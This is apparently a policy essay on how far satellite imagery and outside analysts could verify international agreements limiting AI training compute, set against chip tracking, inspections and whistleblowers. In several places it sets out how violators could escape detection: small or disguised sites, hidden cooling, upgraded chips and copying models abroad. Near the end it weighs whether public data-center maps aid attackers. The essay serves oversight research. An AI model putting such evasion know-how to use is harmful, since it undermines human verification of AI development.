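| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Unusual for a building of only 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind |
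| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | The whole facility fits in a 12 m container |

False alarms might be manageable for the largest sites. If a detector checked a million large buildings around the world and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so at best about one flag in eight or nine would be correct. But a person who spent a minute on each flagged building could check them all in under five weeks of full-time work. The detector would still miss sites with hidden cooling equipment and might flag many Bitcoin mines.

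### What the outside of a building cannot show

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation's study, they reasoned that images reveal little about the type, number or power use of the chips in a data center. The study argues that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large chillers are hard to hide and that capacity can be estimated within "surprisingly narrow margins".

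Epoch AI's results are good for estimating a data center's power capacity, at least when its cooling equipment is visible, but less useful for estimating how much power it uses. Data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, and counting cooling towers cannot show where in that range a site falls.

Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips are harder to answer. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip at a site from who owns the site, when it opened and which chips the owner had bought by then. Its estimates for three sites, and the computing capacity per megawatt calculated from them, show the effect of this assumption.

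| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

On these figures, a megawatt at Colossus 2 provides about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could misjudge the computing capacity by that much. Owners can also replace old chips without changing anything outdoors. Epoch AI expects Omaha's computing capacity to grow 4.5 times by late 2028, while its power grows 1.7 times.

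The Federation's study suggests that images of a half-built hall might show how many rows of racks it will contain, which would help in estimating the number of chips. The images would not show what kind of chips the racks will hold.

Scher and Thiergart also doubted that satellites could tell AI data centers from ordinary ones. Epoch AI did tell them apart at Horinger by their cooling, which was sufficient for AI work in two of the three zones but not in the third. This method would not work on Amazon's standard buildings.

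Images also do not show who is using the chips or what for. AI companies often rent computing power from other firms under secret arrangements. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

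## What outside monitoring could do for an AI agreement

No international agreement limits AI development yet, but calls for one grew in 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. In September the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

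How much outside analysts could contribute depends on what an agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | Example of a rule | What satellites can show |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | No undeclared sites above a certain size | The building, its cooling and its power supply, if the site is large |
| Training runs | No model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Whether a site is big enough for such a run, but not whether one took place |
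| Uses of models | No training at a site meant only for running finished models | Almost nothing |

The figure 10^26 refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that many proposals limit compute because it requires large amounts of physical equipment, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

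Rules about use are the hardest to check from outside. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a company that wants to prove it is running a particular model that has passed certain safety tests. The building would look the same whichever model the company was running.

### Ten ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early overview by Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each requires.

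| Group | Methods | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Little or no access to the other country |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The other country's permission |
| Hardware-dependent | Chips that reveal their location or report forbidden uses | Rules for chip manufacturers |

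The first group is broader than the Cold War treaties' national technical means, which did not include whistleblowers or bank records. Outside analysts could contribute most to remote sensing. They can also study trade records, but they cannot order a bank to report a suspicious purchase.

Wasil and colleagues wanted verification to provide warnings that are both early and reliable. Satellite images can reveal a large data center long before anyone trains a model there, but they are much less reliable evidence of what the owner will do with it. As a precedent, the paper cites Open Nuclear Network's work on China's Lop Nur test site. That site was already well known, so the work provides little evidence about finding hidden ones.

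The paper covers unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, and leaves unauthorized uses of models to later research. According to the paper, national technical means are poor at detecting violations that involve only software.

### Newer proposals rely on chips and people

Later proposals give satellites a smaller part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

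- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The six-layer proposal mentions satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements. That makes sense given its goal of establishing which models, data and code a data center used. Three of the layers depend on people with inside knowledge, as Rotblat's plan for citizen reporting did. These layers are also closer to being ready, since much of the technology for the other three does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

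*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years, using special hardware and a jointly checked data center for sensitive calculations. It predicts that verification will be much harder for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Mobile missiles posed a similar problem for negotiators in 1972.

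Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Six include satellites, seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. Their comparison divides the work into three jobs: stopping known chips from being used to break the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. Satellites help mainly with the last job, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become impossible first as the limits get lower.

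They also point out that states that track every new chip from the factory need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Tracking new chips is plausible because so few companies make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them.

Outside analysts might do some of their most useful work before an agreement exists. States joining it would have to declare their data centers, and inspectors could compare the declarations with maps and images that analysts had already published. A state could not easily leave out a site whose construction analysts had followed for two years. But Epoch AI's map covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing, so a declaration that matched it could still be badly incomplete.

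Two recent plans depend on that first count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training compute and check compliance by tracking chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods suggests that inspectors could visit data centers and count the chips by hand, much as inspectors checked missiles under the START treaties.

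The other is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American research group, published in July 2026. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would track 98.5 percent of chips at audited sites. The plan assumes they would have about ten years before computing that nobody can track becomes a realistic alternative. If the other 1.5 percent were a share of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, about 300,000 would be untracked.

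Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting what companies use their chips for. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing used to make models more capable from 66 to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. It logs every job, publishes the totals perhaps every two weeks, and lets an outside auditor check them. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

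None of this would be visible from orbit, because a chip gives off much the same heat whether it is training a model or running one for customers. Satellites could help with one loophole that Dean and Larsen list, computing that is not recorded in the company's logs. Analysts who know the size of a company's data centers could check whether the total computing it reports is plausible.

### How large a building a training run needs

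Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. The size of the smallest site that could break the rule in 90 days follows from four steps:

1. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, completes 4 × 10^14 useful ones if the software keeps it 40 percent busy.
2. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.
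3. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 32,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling and other overheads, they need about 45 MW.

That is just below the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists begins its study of data centers, and well above the 10 MW at which detection may start to fail. But Epoch AI, whose map omits many sites of this size, told 404 Media that sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

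With newer chips, the same run would fit in a smaller building. It would need only about 17 MW, including overheads, with the mix of chips that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in late 2028. Omaha will probably still have some older chips then, so a site with only the newest ones would need even less. Spreading the run over a year would also reduce the power needed, to about 11 MW with H100s or 4 MW with the 2028 mix.

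The table repeats the 90-day calculation for other limits. The last column shows how many proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training above each limit.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed | Power with H100s | Power with Omaha's 2028 mix | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | 450 MW | 170 MW | 2 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 17 MW | 0 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1.7 MW | 1 |
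| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.17 MW | 1 (MIRI) |

If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, analysts would have a good chance of finding any site large enough to break it within 90 days. If it were 10^25 FLOP, such a site could pass for a hospital or a supermarket. MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s, which draw around 22 kW, and satellites would not help with groups that small.

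Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site could already complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks, and that the much larger Colossus 2 could do it in about two days. Satellite images can show how big these sites are, but not whether they broke the rule. Outside monitoring can therefore rule out a banned run only at smaller data centers that lack the power for one.

### Training compute is lower than outsiders thought

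On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company later clarified that its figures include the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

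A limit of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew much the same conclusion. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed a California law on AI safety. Since June 2026 it has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25.

That may be sensible for a government that can require companies to report their own figures. It suits outside monitoring much less well, because it shrinks the smallest relevant site from 45 MW to 4.5 MW. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. If so, a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year, and lowering it to keep up would make violations harder to see.

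backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that the two governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If powerful models need less compute than its authors thought, small hidden projects become dangerous sooner. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26. He guesses that one of them used about three times as much.

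The disclosure shows that outsiders' estimates were consistently too high, although it does not show that anyone could have trained the best model of 2026 in a 45 MW building. The error matters even if the most dangerous models still need far more compute. Analysts who overestimate will accuse companies that have kept to the limit, and negotiators who rely on the same estimates may set the limit so high that it restricts nobody.

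Companies could help by publishing each model's training compute after a delay of, say, a year. Analysts would record their estimates beforehand and then measure their errors. The leading companies now mostly keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

Kaplan's post is mainly about a different kind of limit, suggested by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss would track capability more closely than a count of operations does, but only someone with access to the model can measure it.

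### What carries over from missiles

Anthropic has written that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Live in the Future quotes this line and argues that it understates the problem and that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. The IAEA spent $418 million on safeguards in 2022 and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities. Live in the Future says these checks work because nuclear programs need reactors and enrichment plants, while an AI company can train a model on the same chips that serve its customers.

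This assessment is right about training runs but too pessimistic about buildings. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs cooling equipment and a power supply that are at least as conspicuous as a silo field. Analysts can study the site for months, and a government without spy satellites can buy the same images and check the finding. Images also reveal fewer company secrets than an inspection would, which eases the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing too much.

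Three differences make an AI agreement harder to monitor. The first is that a silo is useful for little except launching missiles, while most data centers are used for lawful work. An agreement could partly solve this by requiring states to gather their AI chips at declared sites, as MIRI's draft does. An analyst who found a large AI data center would then only have to check whether it had been declared. States could also agree to leave cooling equipment in view, much as the INF Treaty required them to slide back the roofs of missile shelters.

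Unlike a missile, a trained model can be copied and sent to another country over the internet. Closing the data center where it was trained does not undo the violation, so a satellite image that arrives after the training run may be too late.

Finally, a single violation could matter more under an AI agreement than under a missile treaty. Morić and Korda can accept a system that misses a few warheads because those would not change the strategic balance. But one hidden training run could produce a model that its owner can copy at almost no cost. Running many copies still takes many chips, so a violator that wanted to use the model widely might need a large site. Even so, an AI agreement would need to catch small violations more reliably than a missile treaty does, and satellites are worst at detecting small violations.

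Outside findings would be most useful as a reason for inspecting a site. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which one side can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. A published image of an undeclared building with rows of cooling towers would be a good reason to demand an inspection. The agreement could also require a state to explain any such building within a fixed time, no matter who found it.

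### Whether public maps create targets

Anyone can open Epoch AI's interactive map and see where the largest AI data centers are, who operates them and how much power they can use. This public information helps verification, but it might also help someone who wants to attack the data centers.

The map probably adds little for a government with its own satellites, since most of these sites are already public knowledge. A small armed group or a state without satellites would learn more, particularly from images that label substations and cooling equipment. Delaying the images' release would not help, because the equipment stays in place for years. Data centers are much easier to damage than hardened silos.

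Exposed missiles can make war more likely, because a state that expects to lose them may fire them first. It is less clear that exposed data centers would do the same, since losing one does not take away a state's ability to retaliate. The danger would come from leaders who believed that a rival was close to a decisive advantage in AI and that bombing a few data centers could prevent it.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* regards some vulnerability as useful. It considers a breakdown of the agreement a bigger risk than secret projects, and recommends preparing for one so that the two sides could still limit each other's computing. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat might discourage either side from leaving the agreement, but it would work only if each side could reach the other's data centers and neither could gain by striking first. Gathering chips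 at a few known sites makes a first strike easier.

The case for publishing the location and approximate size of large data centers is strong, since rival governments can find both without help. Publishing detailed labels of power and cooling equipment is harder to justify, although other researchers need them to check estimates of a site's capacity. Mapmakers could publish the estimates and share the labeled images only with researchers and inspectors who need them.
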